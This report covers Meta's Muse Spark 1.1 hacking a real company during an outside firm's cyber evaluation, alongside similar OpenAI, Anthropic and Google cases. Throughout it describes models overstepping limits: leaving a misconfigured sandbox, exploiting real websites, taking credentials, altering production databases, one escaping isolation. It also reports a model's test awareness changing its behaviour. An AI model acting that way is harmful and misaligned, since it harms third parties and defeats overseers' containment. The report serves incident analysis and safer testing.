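# Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the hacking of an outside company during testing (August 2026)

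## Hacking tests for AI models, and the companies involved in this one

Muse Spark 1.1 is an AI model that Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, released on 9 July 2026. An outside testing firm, Irregular, was measuring the model's hacking ability when it reached the internet and broke into the systems of a real company, which Meta has not named. Meta confirmed the break-in in early August 2026. Two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already disclosed similar cases, and Google confirmed one in September. Meta has published little about the Muse Spark case. Much of the public detail about the test comes from Irregular and from Anthropic, whose models Irregular also tested, and applying that detail to Muse Spark 1.1 is an inference.

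### How a hacking test works

A model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. Irregular's *Publications*, a list of the firm's research, calls such abilities "dual-use". Before releasing a model, developers therefore want to know how well it can attack computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), test results help the company design the safeguards that a model needs on release. Anthropic began these tests in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 exercises. As its models improved, it added harder sets, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

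Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, a format that human security specialists also use for training. The tester builds a small simulated network, often presented as a fictional company's, and hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on one of its machines. The model gets access to a different machine and written instructions. In the exercises that Anthropic describes, the instructions describe the fictional scenario and the task, which is to break into the machine that holds the flag and retrieve it, but they don't specify a method.

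From there the model works by trial and error. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. It might scan the network for machines that respond, guess a weak password on one of them, and find a stored login there that gives access to another. A long exercise can take hundreds of these exchanges. The model passes if it returns the flag. This makes scoring simple, because a model that never got in would have no way to obtain the flag.

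Some tests are much more elaborate. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a set of exercises that the firm models on real attacks. They have several stages and a full simulated environment, and they test whether an AI system could run a hacking campaign by itself. The test that went wrong was one of these exercises.

A run is one attempt by a model at one exercise, from the first instruction to the end. The transcript of a run records the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued and the replies it received. Readers need to distinguish runs from incidents to understand the companies' figures, because a tester will usually put a model through the same exercise many times and several runs can reach the same victim. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs, four of which reached the same organisation.

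To find out whether anything went wrong, a company searches its transcripts. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, though that figure includes training sessions and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. People cannot read that many records, so Anthropic used automated scans and its own model, Claude, to go through them.

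### Why the test environment has to be sealed

Developers of the strongest models often release them with cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking requests or actions. A capture-the-flag exercise consists almost entirely of hacking, so a working classifier would stop the model at its first serious attempt, and the score would measure the filter instead of the model's ability. Testers who want to measure that ability switch the classifier off. Anthropic calls this standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations.

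Developers also train models to refuse harmful work, and switching off the classifier does not remove that training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack this training, but the models in its July incidents had it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has less reason than usual to refuse, because the tester has told it that breaking in is the task and that the target is fictional.

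Most of the protection therefore has to come from the test environment, or sandbox. This is the set of computers and simulated networks on which the model works, and it is supposed to have no connection to the internet. A password attack that harms nobody when aimed at an invented company's server would be a real intrusion if the same commands were sent to a real one. Anthropic writes that testing without the release safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It also says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did in the July incidents.

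A model can get out of a test environment in different ways, which news coverage tends to treat as the same. In a sandbox escape, the model defeats a working barrier. OpenAI disclosed such a case on 21 July 2026. Several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to break out of an isolated environment, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's models, by contrast, used a connection that was already open because of what the company calls a misconfiguration, an error in setting up the environment that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

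Some tests give the model internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this in a capture-the-flag exercise for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. An out-of-scope action is one against a system that the test did not authorise the model to touch, and a model can take one without escaping from its test environment.

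These differences affect what an outsider can learn from a case. An escape shows that a model was able to defeat a barrier and did so. When a model uses a connection that someone left open, the first lesson is about the people who built and checked the environment. Much of the argument over these incidents is about whether the model behaved acceptably once it was outside, which the open connection does not settle.

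### Meta's Muse Spark models

Meta developed Muse Spark after its previous model, Llama 4, was poorly received in April 2025. Two months later, the company spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit released Muse Spark, its first model, on 8 April 2026. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, described it as competitive with the leading models but not better across the board. It was Meta's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* lists using software tools and coordinating several AI agents among its abilities.

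Anyone could download and run Meta's earlier Llama models, but the company kept the first Muse Spark to itself, apart from a private preview for selected partners. Meta conceded at the time that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks it had to carry out on its own.

Version 1.1, released on 9 July, was meant to close that gap. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) that it built the model for "agentic tasks", in which a person gives the model a goal and it takes many steps towards that goal by itself, using other software, instead of replying and waiting as an ordinary chatbot would. In one of Meta's examples, the user provides a smartphone video of something they want to sell. The model picks out usable photographs, identifies the product and uses the user's web browser to post an advertisement. Meta also trained the model to write small programs when that is quicker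 than clicking, to hand parts of a job to subordinate copies of itself, and to keep track of up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) of earlier work.

A model that can navigate unfamiliar software, write its own scripts and follow a plan over hundreds of steps has many of the skills needed for a capture-the-flag exercise, even though none of these are hacking skills as such. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 for hacking risk before release and reported that it was within safe margins.

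With version 1.1, Meta also began selling access to outside developers, through an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.25 per million tokens it produces, less than Anthropic charged for its Opus model. Muse Spark 1.1 had been on the market for about a month when Meta confirmed the break-in.

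Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the original Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. According to Kahn, Meta looked into this and found early signs that the awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of tests, but did not consider it a reason to hold back the release. In the hacking cases at Anthropic, by contrast, models mistook real systems for part of a test. Apollo's finding comes from tests of the April model's values, so it gives at most a hint of how version 1.1 would judge its surroundings in a hacking exercise.

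Meta has since released newer models. Campbell's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.2 came out on 5 August with a coding tool. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta says it trained this version to confirm with the user before taking consequential actions, and presents the change as an improvement in collaboration. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a more capable series on 12 October. Three days later, Meta returned to its earlier practice of releasing open models. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2.

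### Irregular and the problem of internet access

Developers run many hacking tests themselves and buy others from outside companies. Anthropic explains that outside testers provide a wider range of scenarios than one company could build alone, and an assessment that does not come from the model's maker.

Irregular is one of the best-known firms in this business. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and had raised $80 million by September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). It mainly runs AI models through simulated attacks to see how much damage they could do if misused and how well they withstand attacks. It also sells defensive tools and has developed a scoring system, SOLVE, that rates the difficulty of hacking exercises.

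OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic has used the firm since at least Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. For two Claude models later that year, Irregular ran 48 exercises, which included attacks on websites and networks, cryptography, and the analysis of compiled programs. The British government uses SOLVE, and researchers at Google DeepMind have cited the firm's work. Because there are few specialist testers and they share many customers, a fault in one exercise can affect the models of several competing laboratories.

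Irregular usually completes testing before a release in 48 to 72 hours. The firm says this typically involves at least thousands of simulations, because it runs the new model alongside at least one older model for comparison and varies the settings to cover different threats. It does not say how much of the time goes to checking the environment beforehand or reading transcripts afterwards.

Testers also have to decide how much internet access to give the model. Real attackers constantly use the internet to look up their targets, download tools and find leaked passwords. A model that cannot do these things may look less dangerous in the test than it would be after release, and a developer who trusted the result would release it with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular argues for this reason that controlled internet access is "at times critical" to a realistic test, though it acknowledges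 that such access may let a model out of its container. The UK AI Security Institute evidently agreed, since internet access was standard in its hacking tests until the Mythos 5 case.

Realistic tests carry another risk, even when testers intend to block internet access. Testers give their invented companies convincing detail because success against a crude target shows little about a model's ability. The more convincing the detail, the harder it is for a model to tell from a system's appearance whether the system is real. Anthropic says of its own incidents that a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the simulation, because these tests normally contain such targets.

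## What Meta said, what was reported and what is unknown

Meta's public account of the break-in is a few sentences long. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called it "very brief and vague" on the American radio network NPR, and reported that Meta would not disclose more about what its model had done. Most of the other details come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, the technology news site that broke the story. Later coverage often mixed these details with Meta's account, and some of it attributed to Meta claims that only one unnamed person had made.

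### Meta's statement

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, has one of the fullest versions of Meta's statement. Meta's spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation", and that the model then exploited a security vulnerability. Irregular notified Meta of the breach. Meta said it was investigating and would issue "a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

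The claim about the misconfiguration has the best support because Irregular, the company said to be at fault, accepted it. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey's Reuters report, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, quotes Irregular's spokesperson as calling the fault the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Some coverage gave a different impression. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) opens by saying that the model "accessed the internet on its own", then quotes Meta's explanation that the set-up had let it through.

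Meta's description of the attack is narrower than the headlines. The spokesperson said the model had exploited a vulnerability "in a third-party service", which could mean a website or program that the victim ran itself or one that it rented from another supplier. The quoted words don't describe what the model did after exploiting the flaw, or how far into the victim's systems it got.

The spokesperson added that this had happened "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies". The instances reported by then included OpenAI's sandbox escape and Anthropic's misconfiguration, and Meta's statement could refer to either. Only Irregular's comment links the Meta case specifically to Anthropic's.

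Gold reported that Irregular notified Meta, a detail missing from the Reuters and Atlanta Journal-Constitution articles. The notification suggests that Meta did not discover the intrusion itself, or at least that Irregular discovered it first. Meta did not say when it was notified.

Meta's promise of a retrospective is well documented, since the company made it to more than one outlet. Meta emailed it to Fortune in almost the same words that Gold quoted (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

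### What the anonymous sources added

Jyoti Mann of The Information attributed the outline of the story to several "people familiar with the matter". They said a Meta model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another company, and that Irregular had worked on the test. Three further details came from just one of them: the model was Muse Spark 1.1, it had changed the victim's internal systems, and it had reached the internet because the sandbox had been set up incorrectly.

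Meta and Irregular both confirmed the error, which makes this person's other two claims more credible but doesn't prove them. The person may know in general terms why the test failed without having seen a record of what the model changed.

The claim about changes has also grown as it was repeated. Pardesi and colleagues wrote that the model had altered the company's internal systems, and credited The Information. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) says the model made "several changes", but gives no source for the number. As far as the published record shows, all these reports go back to the same person, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

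In the statement quoted by news outlets, Meta's spokesperson referred only to "one of our models". Gold wrote "Muse Spark" outside the quotation marks, without a version number. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) states that Meta disclosed the incident without specifying the model, and that the name came from The Information. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case as incident 1649 on its *Muse Spark 1.1* page. Its August entry notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was involved.

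Other writers attributed the name "Muse Spark 1.1" to Meta. Cyber Daily used it to introduce the company's statement, just before the quotation. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company had "disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model" had hacked a third party. The senator's footnote for that sentence cites Reuters, which had taken the name from The Information.

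The identification is still probably right. Meta answered The Information's questions and gave other outlets a statement, and none of these outlets reported that Meta disputed the name. Meta's own test results also show that it put Muse Spark 1.1 through exercises designed by Irregular. But those results also cover Muse Spark 1.0, and Meta was about to release version 1.2 when the news broke, so the use of Irregular's exercises does not by itself identify 1.1 as the model involved.

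A different unnamed source, "familiar with the situation", told CNN's Gold that models have limited internet access in some testing environments, and that in this case there had been a rare "issue in the setup". It is unclear from this whether the model was supposed to have no internet access or a restricted connection that turned out to be wider than intended. Meta's phrase "inadvertently allowed" fits the first possibility better but does not exclude the second.

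The model probably hacked only one company. Meta referred to one service and The Information to one company. Huo said on air that the model had hacked "some real companies", but the plural was probably a slip in a live conversation.

### The date of the confirmation and the launch of Muse Code

News reports disagree about when this became public. Pardesi and colleagues wrote that Meta spoke on Wednesday (5 August 2026) and that The Information had published its story earlier that day. Gold and SiliconANGLE also give Wednesday. Blunt Rochester's letter of 7 August dates Meta's disclosure to the 5th and cites Reuters and Guardian articles from that day.

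Osmonbekov, however, put The Information's report on Thursday 6 August, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution has "Meta said Thursday".

Wednesday is correct. Fortune published Osmonbekov's article at 3 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, had already quoted CNN's sentence that a spokesperson "confirmed on Wednesday" in a post stamped 12:25 a.m. on 6 August. Whichever time zone the stamp uses, CNN's story was out many hours before Fortune's. The most likely explanation for the Thursday dates is that Meta sent its statement to different newsrooms on different days, and that some reporters used the day they received it. That would account for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's wording, but not for Fortune's date for The Information's story, which is a day late.

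An early version of Wednesday's Reuters story, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), relays comments that Meta's spokesperson had made to The Information and notes that Meta had not yet replied to Reuters. Meta's first known comments were therefore a response to a journalist who already had the story. Blunt Rochester thanked the company for having "publicly shared its preliminary findings", which makes the disclosure sound more voluntary than it was. The record does not show whether Meta had intended to publish something later anyway or to stay silent.

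Meta also launched Muse Code on Wednesday, a tool that writes and debugs software for developers. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI coding tool powered by Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) describes a product that can check its own results, handle long projects and run several subordinate agents at once. It was Meta's first coding agent, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) reports that it came out as a beta, or trial version. It competes mainly with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Osmonbekov points out that businesses pay for such tools because they can work unsupervised, which made the launch an awkward time for news that a model had attacked the wrong target.

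Muse Code runs on Muse Spark 1.2. No source connects that version with the break-in, but it is closely related to the model that The Information named. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement in which Meta calls version 1.2 "a coding-focused update to Muse Spark 1.1".

The Fortune headline and Huo both drew attention to the timing. The coincidence is weak evidence, because Meta chose the day of the launch but The Information chose when to publish its story, and Meta's confirmation followed from that. The spokesperson described an investigation that was already under way, which implies that some people at Meta knew of the breach by the time of the launch or within hours of it.

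### What Meta has left out

Neither Meta nor The Information has identified the victim, whose industry, size and country are also unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot ask the victim for its account or check whether it is one of the organisations that Anthropic's models also entered.

The nature of the vulnerability is also unclear. "A security vulnerability" could mean a previously unknown flaw in well-defended software, or an old one that the victim had never fixed. Irregular's spokesperson told Reuters that the incident did not involve a "sophisticated cyber action", which suggests something simple, though Irregular has an interest in making the incident sound minor.

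The test results that Meta published with the model on 9 July give this some independent support. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model solved 92.9% of the Cybench exercises on a single attempt, up from 65.4% for Muse Spark 1.0. On CyberGym, which asks a model to trigger specific known flaws in real open-source programs, it succeeded in 59.0% of 1,507 tasks. It did far worse on ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn a known flaw in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. Muse Spark 1.1 completed five of 869 tasks within two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216 in the same time, though the companies used different set-ups.

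A model with those scores could plausibly get into a poorly protected server but would be much less likely to break into hardened software. An easy target is therefore the better guess, but neither company has described the flaw.

Meta has not dated the run either. It may have taken place during the testing described in the July evaluation report, for which Meta used two sets of exercises by Irregular. One consists of 40 short challenges that each test a single skill. The other, CyScenarioBench, has ten long scenarios in which the model must work its way through several networked machines. Muse Spark 1.1 attempted each scenario 20 times and completed a scenario in one of the 200 runs. In six of the ten scenarios, it gained at least an initial foothold on the simulated network.

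Irregular has described the exercise that went wrong as one of its multi-stage simulations of a real attack, and CyScenarioBench fits that description. If the break-in happened during those 200 runs, it took place before 9 July, at least four weeks before the public heard of it. This timing is an inference, since Meta could have tested the model again after its release or used another of Irregular's exercises. The report's passages on Irregular's exercises mention no contact with a real system, which would be unsurprising if the break-in came later or if Meta did not yet know about it.

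Anthropic published the number of runs involved in its own cases, but Meta did not. Meta referred to "the model" and a single exploit, without saying how often the model had attempted the exercise, whether other attempts had reached the same victim, or how many past tests it had checked. One bad run out of hundreds would suggest unusual behaviour, while the same result in every run with an open connection would suggest that the model attacks whatever it can reach.

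Breaking into a server nearly always leaves some trace, and "changes to its internal systems" could mean anything from a harmless test file or a new user account to a deleted database. SiliconANGLE noted that it was unclear whether the model had also gained access to internal data. The public has at least an outline of Anthropic's cases. According to Huo's summary, one model took production data from a company and another used malware to steal login credentials. Irregular said there are "no current open issues", which may mean that someone has repaired the damage at Meta's victim, or only that Irregular has closed the connection.

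The largest unknown is the model's reasoning, because Meta has released no part of the transcript. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model noticed that it had reached a real company. It may have believed the company was part of the exercise, as some of Anthropic's models did, or had doubts and carried on, or never considered the question. Meta's statement is compatible with all of these possibilities, which would lead to very different judgements of the model.

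It is also unclear which configuration of the model Meta was testing. The evaluation report distinguishes between the model without outside filters, the version that customers use with those filters, and a "helpful-only" variant. Meta wrote there that it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 met its "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity without protective measures. It released the model on the grounds that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". If those safeguards were off during the test, the break-in is poor evidence of how the commercial product would behave, but if some were on, they failed to prevent it. Blunt Rochester asked Meta about this and most of the other gaps.

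### The promised retrospective

Meta set no date for the retrospective it promised "once we have all the facts", so the company decides when that is. Four weeks later, on 2 September, its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, gave an interview about the release of Muse Spark 1.3. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) describes the incident in one sentence, as a case in which a contractor had given a model internet access, and does not mention a retrospective. Wang called safety "one of the most important topics internally right now". He said Meta had increased its spending on safety and alignment but had "not yet had to pause" any work. He did not link the increase to the break-in in the remarks that Axios published.

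Web searches in early December 2026 found no retrospective and no evaluation reports for Muse Spark 1.2, Muse Spark 1.3 or Muse Wonder, in which Meta might have described the incident. Meta may still have published something, because the searches did not cover its research blog and search engines can take months to list a new page. The latest mention of the incident they found was the Axios article.

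## How a sealed test came to reach a real company

In mid-August 2026, after Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all spoken publicly, Irregular, the firm that built the test, published its own account of what had gone wrong. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* describes it as an unsigned blog post. The post is Irregular's fullest description of the test, and most of it covers a single exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described what appears to be the same exercise from the developer's side. With all three accounts, an outsider can follow one kind of break-in step by step, though not necessarily the kind that happened at Meta.

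Irregular had its reputation at stake when it wrote the post, and the post is incomplete. The firm wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its own case until 18 September. However, the developers agree with Irregular on the main facts, which are that the internet connection was open and the invented company's name matched a real domain.

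### An exercise about a dishonest employee

Irregular designed the exercise to test whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get sensitive data that the employee has no right to see. The data is in a production database, the live database on which the company runs its business. Irregular says its customers and its own analysts had both identified this scenario as an important risk.

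Irregular invented the company and built its systems inside the test environment. The model had to survey those systems, find and use private keys (secret codes that work much like passwords), learn how the target was set up, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Its instructions included the company's name and the target's internal addresses, which work only inside a private network, much as an extension number works only inside one office.

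Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to an existing company or website. This time the check missed a real domain with the same name because, according to Irregular, the domain was not widely known. The firm attributed the error to "human oversight", meaning a mistake by a person.

That does not fully explain the mistake, because anyone can look up whether a domain exists, however obscure it is. Either Irregular's check was less thorough than such a lookup, perhaps an ordinary web search, or someone registered the domain after Irregular chose the name. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run because people constantly create new domains, but it has not said whether that happened here.

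The coincidence could do harm only because the internet connection was live. In a sealed environment, a model that tried the real domain would have received no reply. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both report that the models had also been told they had no internet access, which implied that any website that responded must be part of the simulation.

### From the simulated company to the real one

In the vast majority of runs, the model stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, it tried to get into the real domain, usually late in the run and often after hundreds of turns (a turn is one command and its reply). Irregular points out that nothing in the instructions told the models to do this.

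Anthropic's accounts help to explain the delay. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, each time after running into difficulty with the simulated target. In one run, which Anthropic later analysed closely, the flag was the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. The model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company, and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a web application on the public internet. It was attacking the real site within about 30 actions.

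Irregular says the goal was data in a production database and Anthropic says it was a user's name, but they are probably describing the same exercise. Irregular's post refers readers to "incident 1" of an earlier disclosure, and incident 1 in Anthropic's July report is the name collision.

Breaking into the real site was not technically difficult. According to Irregular, it lacked several common security practices. Models that reached the site exploited vulnerabilities, extracted login credentials and got into a production database. In Anthropic's four runs, that database held several hundred rows of real data.

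OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July and published an account on 4 August. One of its models had exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI stressed that the model had not defeated a barrier or used a previously unknown flaw. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model or say how many runs had reached the site.

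In another instance, a model left the exercise for a different website with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials there. Irregular did not say whose model this was. Google's case has some of the same features, but not enough to show that Irregular was writing about Gemini, Google's model. Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, reports that the fictional company in Google's test also shared its name with a real one. Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into two others with credentials it found in a public repository.

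### Which checks would have stopped it

Several conditions had to hold at once. The connection was open, and the company's name led to a real site. The model had failed to solve the exercise by the intended route and kept trying. Its instructions did not tell it where to stop, and the site's security was weak enough for the model to break in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured environment. Once that failed, the outcome depended on the model and the victim's security.

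Blocking all outbound traffic would have been the most reliable remedy, because it works regardless of what the model believes or what the target is called. Anthropic wrote in September that it believed none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Models can sometimes break through a working barrier, as OpenAI's did on the way to Hugging Face, but the models at Irregular didn't have to break through one.

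Testing the connection beforehand would have worked almost as well, if the test was thorough. In the name-collision case, the model's own machine had direct internet access, so a single request to an outside address would have exposed the fault. In Anthropic's other incidents, Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found inside the exercise, and an internal research model went through the target machines, which were connected to the internet. A tester who tried only the model's machine might have found nothing wrong in either case. Anthropic therefore speaks of validating "all internet access paths". It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and wants them to have the model itself try to get out beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection.

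Rechecking the name would have removed the coincidence but left the connection open. Three of the four incidents Anthropic has disclosed involved no name collision. In one of them, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the internet. In another, a model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. A check for exact matches also would not have ruled out the website whose name was only similar.

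A clear statement of scope in the prompt is harder to judge. Irregular told the model where to find the target, while Anthropic says its prompts put no limit on where the model could look. Both can be true, because giving the model an address doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere. In July Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained what was in and out of scope.

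Anthropic later tested this by replaying parts of the transcripts with small changes. With no changes, Opus 4.7 went on to read from or attack the real site in about 69% of replays, but it never did so when a note from the operator prohibiting access was added. A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity can override the instruction. Since the name-collision runs went wrong after hundreds of turns, a sentence at the top of the prompt might have stopped working by then. But a model that had the rule from the start might never have turned to the real site, and the replays did not test this.

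The UK AI Security Institute's test suggests that telling models only part of the scope does not reliably keep them within it. The prompt identified the networks that the models could attack and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still used outside accounts and services in two of the 19 events that the institute identified. However, the institute had not told the models how they could use their internet access, and OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

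Anthropic now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the configuration fails, whereas the claim becomes false and may lead the model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model whose target is offline often looks for another way to finish. That check would have helped with the machine that shut down after 24 hours. It is unclear whether it would have helped with the name collision. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its target in that exercise, but neither company has said that the exercise was impossible.

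### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding

Nobody disputes that the connection was open, but the companies have given different reasons for it, with different implications for who was at fault.

OpenAI wrote that Irregular's tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet" and that a misconfiguration had connected them. Meta also called it a misconfiguration and named Irregular as the company responsible. By these accounts, everyone had agreed on a sealed environment and Irregular failed to provide one, so the developers' fault would be not checking. The Next Web (2026) read Meta's statement as spreading the responsibility because it also mentioned what the model did next, but Meta blamed only Irregular for the open connection.

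Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has accepted much of this. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports his remarks to Bloomberg on 3 November. Lahav said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day. He also cited time pressure, some of which presumably came from customers who wanted quick results before a release.

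Anthropic gave two explanations in the same report. It first wrote that the model's prompt had wrongly ruled out internet access because of "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and later attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration. A misconfiguration is a mistake in carrying out a plan, whereas a misunderstanding suggests that the two companies had different plans in mind. In that case Anthropic would share the blame, because it told the model there was no internet access without confirming this with the people who ran the environment.

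Anthropic did not say what the misunderstanding was about. In late August and September, it described the cause as a misconfiguration. In July, it had written that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But it presented this as its usual practice after a failure and also said that many factors had contributed, so it was not admitting sole fault.

A source familiar with the matter gave Axios a third version. According to Sabin, the source said Irregular and the AI companies "weren't fully aligned" on testing procedures and safeguards. That left it unclear how the "typically internet-enabled evaluations" were supposed to run. If this is right, tests of this kind normally had an open connection, but nobody had settled whether these particular tests should have one. Both sides would be responsible for that, and "misconfiguration" would understate the developers'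 part in it.

Some of what Irregular has said and done fits this version. In its post, the company defends controlled internet access as sometimes necessary. The first lesson it lists is to document each exercise's set-up and agree it with the customer, "to prevent future misunderstandings". A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, and will not restore it until it has a new way of containing them. The cut-off suggests some of its tests had been given internet access on purpose.

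The dates also suggest that the cause was a default setting nobody questioned. Anthropic's earliest known incident at Irregular took place in January 2026, and others followed from April. Google's cases date from May, and Meta's, according to EconoTimes, from early July. A slip in preparing one test would not normally affect several customers over about six months, although the same mistake could have happened more than once.

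There is also evidence against the Axios source. The source is anonymous and may work for one of the companies involved, all of which have reasons to spread the blame. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that Google's model was not supposed to be able to get online. Irregular has not said that its customers ordered tests with internet access, although saying so would have helped it.

The versions may be compatible. Irregular may have had a standard environment that allowed internet access for tests that needed it, and also used that environment for customers who expected no access, without anyone turning on the isolation controls. This is conjecture, but it would fit Lahav's remarks, both of Anthropic's explanations and the Axios source's account. The written specifications that Irregular agreed with each customer would probably settle the question, but none of the companies has published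 them.

### How much of this applies to Meta

Irregular had already told reporters that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's. BBC News was one of them, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta*. In its post, Irregular wrote that all the later disclosures stemmed from that issue and were "not materially separate incidents".

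Anthropic's three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and a fourth, from January, came from another exercise in the same tester's environment. All four involved an open internet connection, but only one involved a name collision. This contradicts Irregular's statement that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", which encouraged readers to take "issue" to mean the exercise with the unlucky name rather than the open connection.

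Only the open connection can therefore be applied to Meta with confidence, and Meta confirmed it independently. No published document shows that Muse Spark was playing the dishonest employee or that it reached the domain described in Irregular's post. Meta was also not the first to disclose that the test was a capture-the-flag exercise. In a letter of 7 August, Blunt Rochester credited "subsequent reporting" for that information.

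Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Irregular tested the first Muse Spark on the CyScenarioBench scenarios as part of a "new collaboration" with Meta. Given this and Meta's own results for version 1.1, the newer model was probably tested on exercises of the same general type. But neither company has said which of the ten scenarios, if any, went wrong.

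EconoTimes also attributes to Meta several details missing from the company's August statement. In early July, during a test of a prerelease version of Muse Spark 1.1, the model used a vulnerability to access information and altered a website's database. Meta's security staff reviewed over 10,000 records of the model's actions. The article does not say where Meta disclosed this, but it implies that the company had given a fuller account by early November. If the details are accurate, The Information's one unnamed source is no longer the only source for the model's version and the changes to the victim's systems. The break-in would also have happened only days before the model's release.

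A website with an altered database resembles the name-collision case, in which Opus 4.7 changed user records and OpenAI's model exploited a website. This resemblance makes it somewhat more likely that Muse Spark was working on the same exercise, but it is far from proof. Many websites have databases, and Mythos 5 got into a company's database without any name collision.

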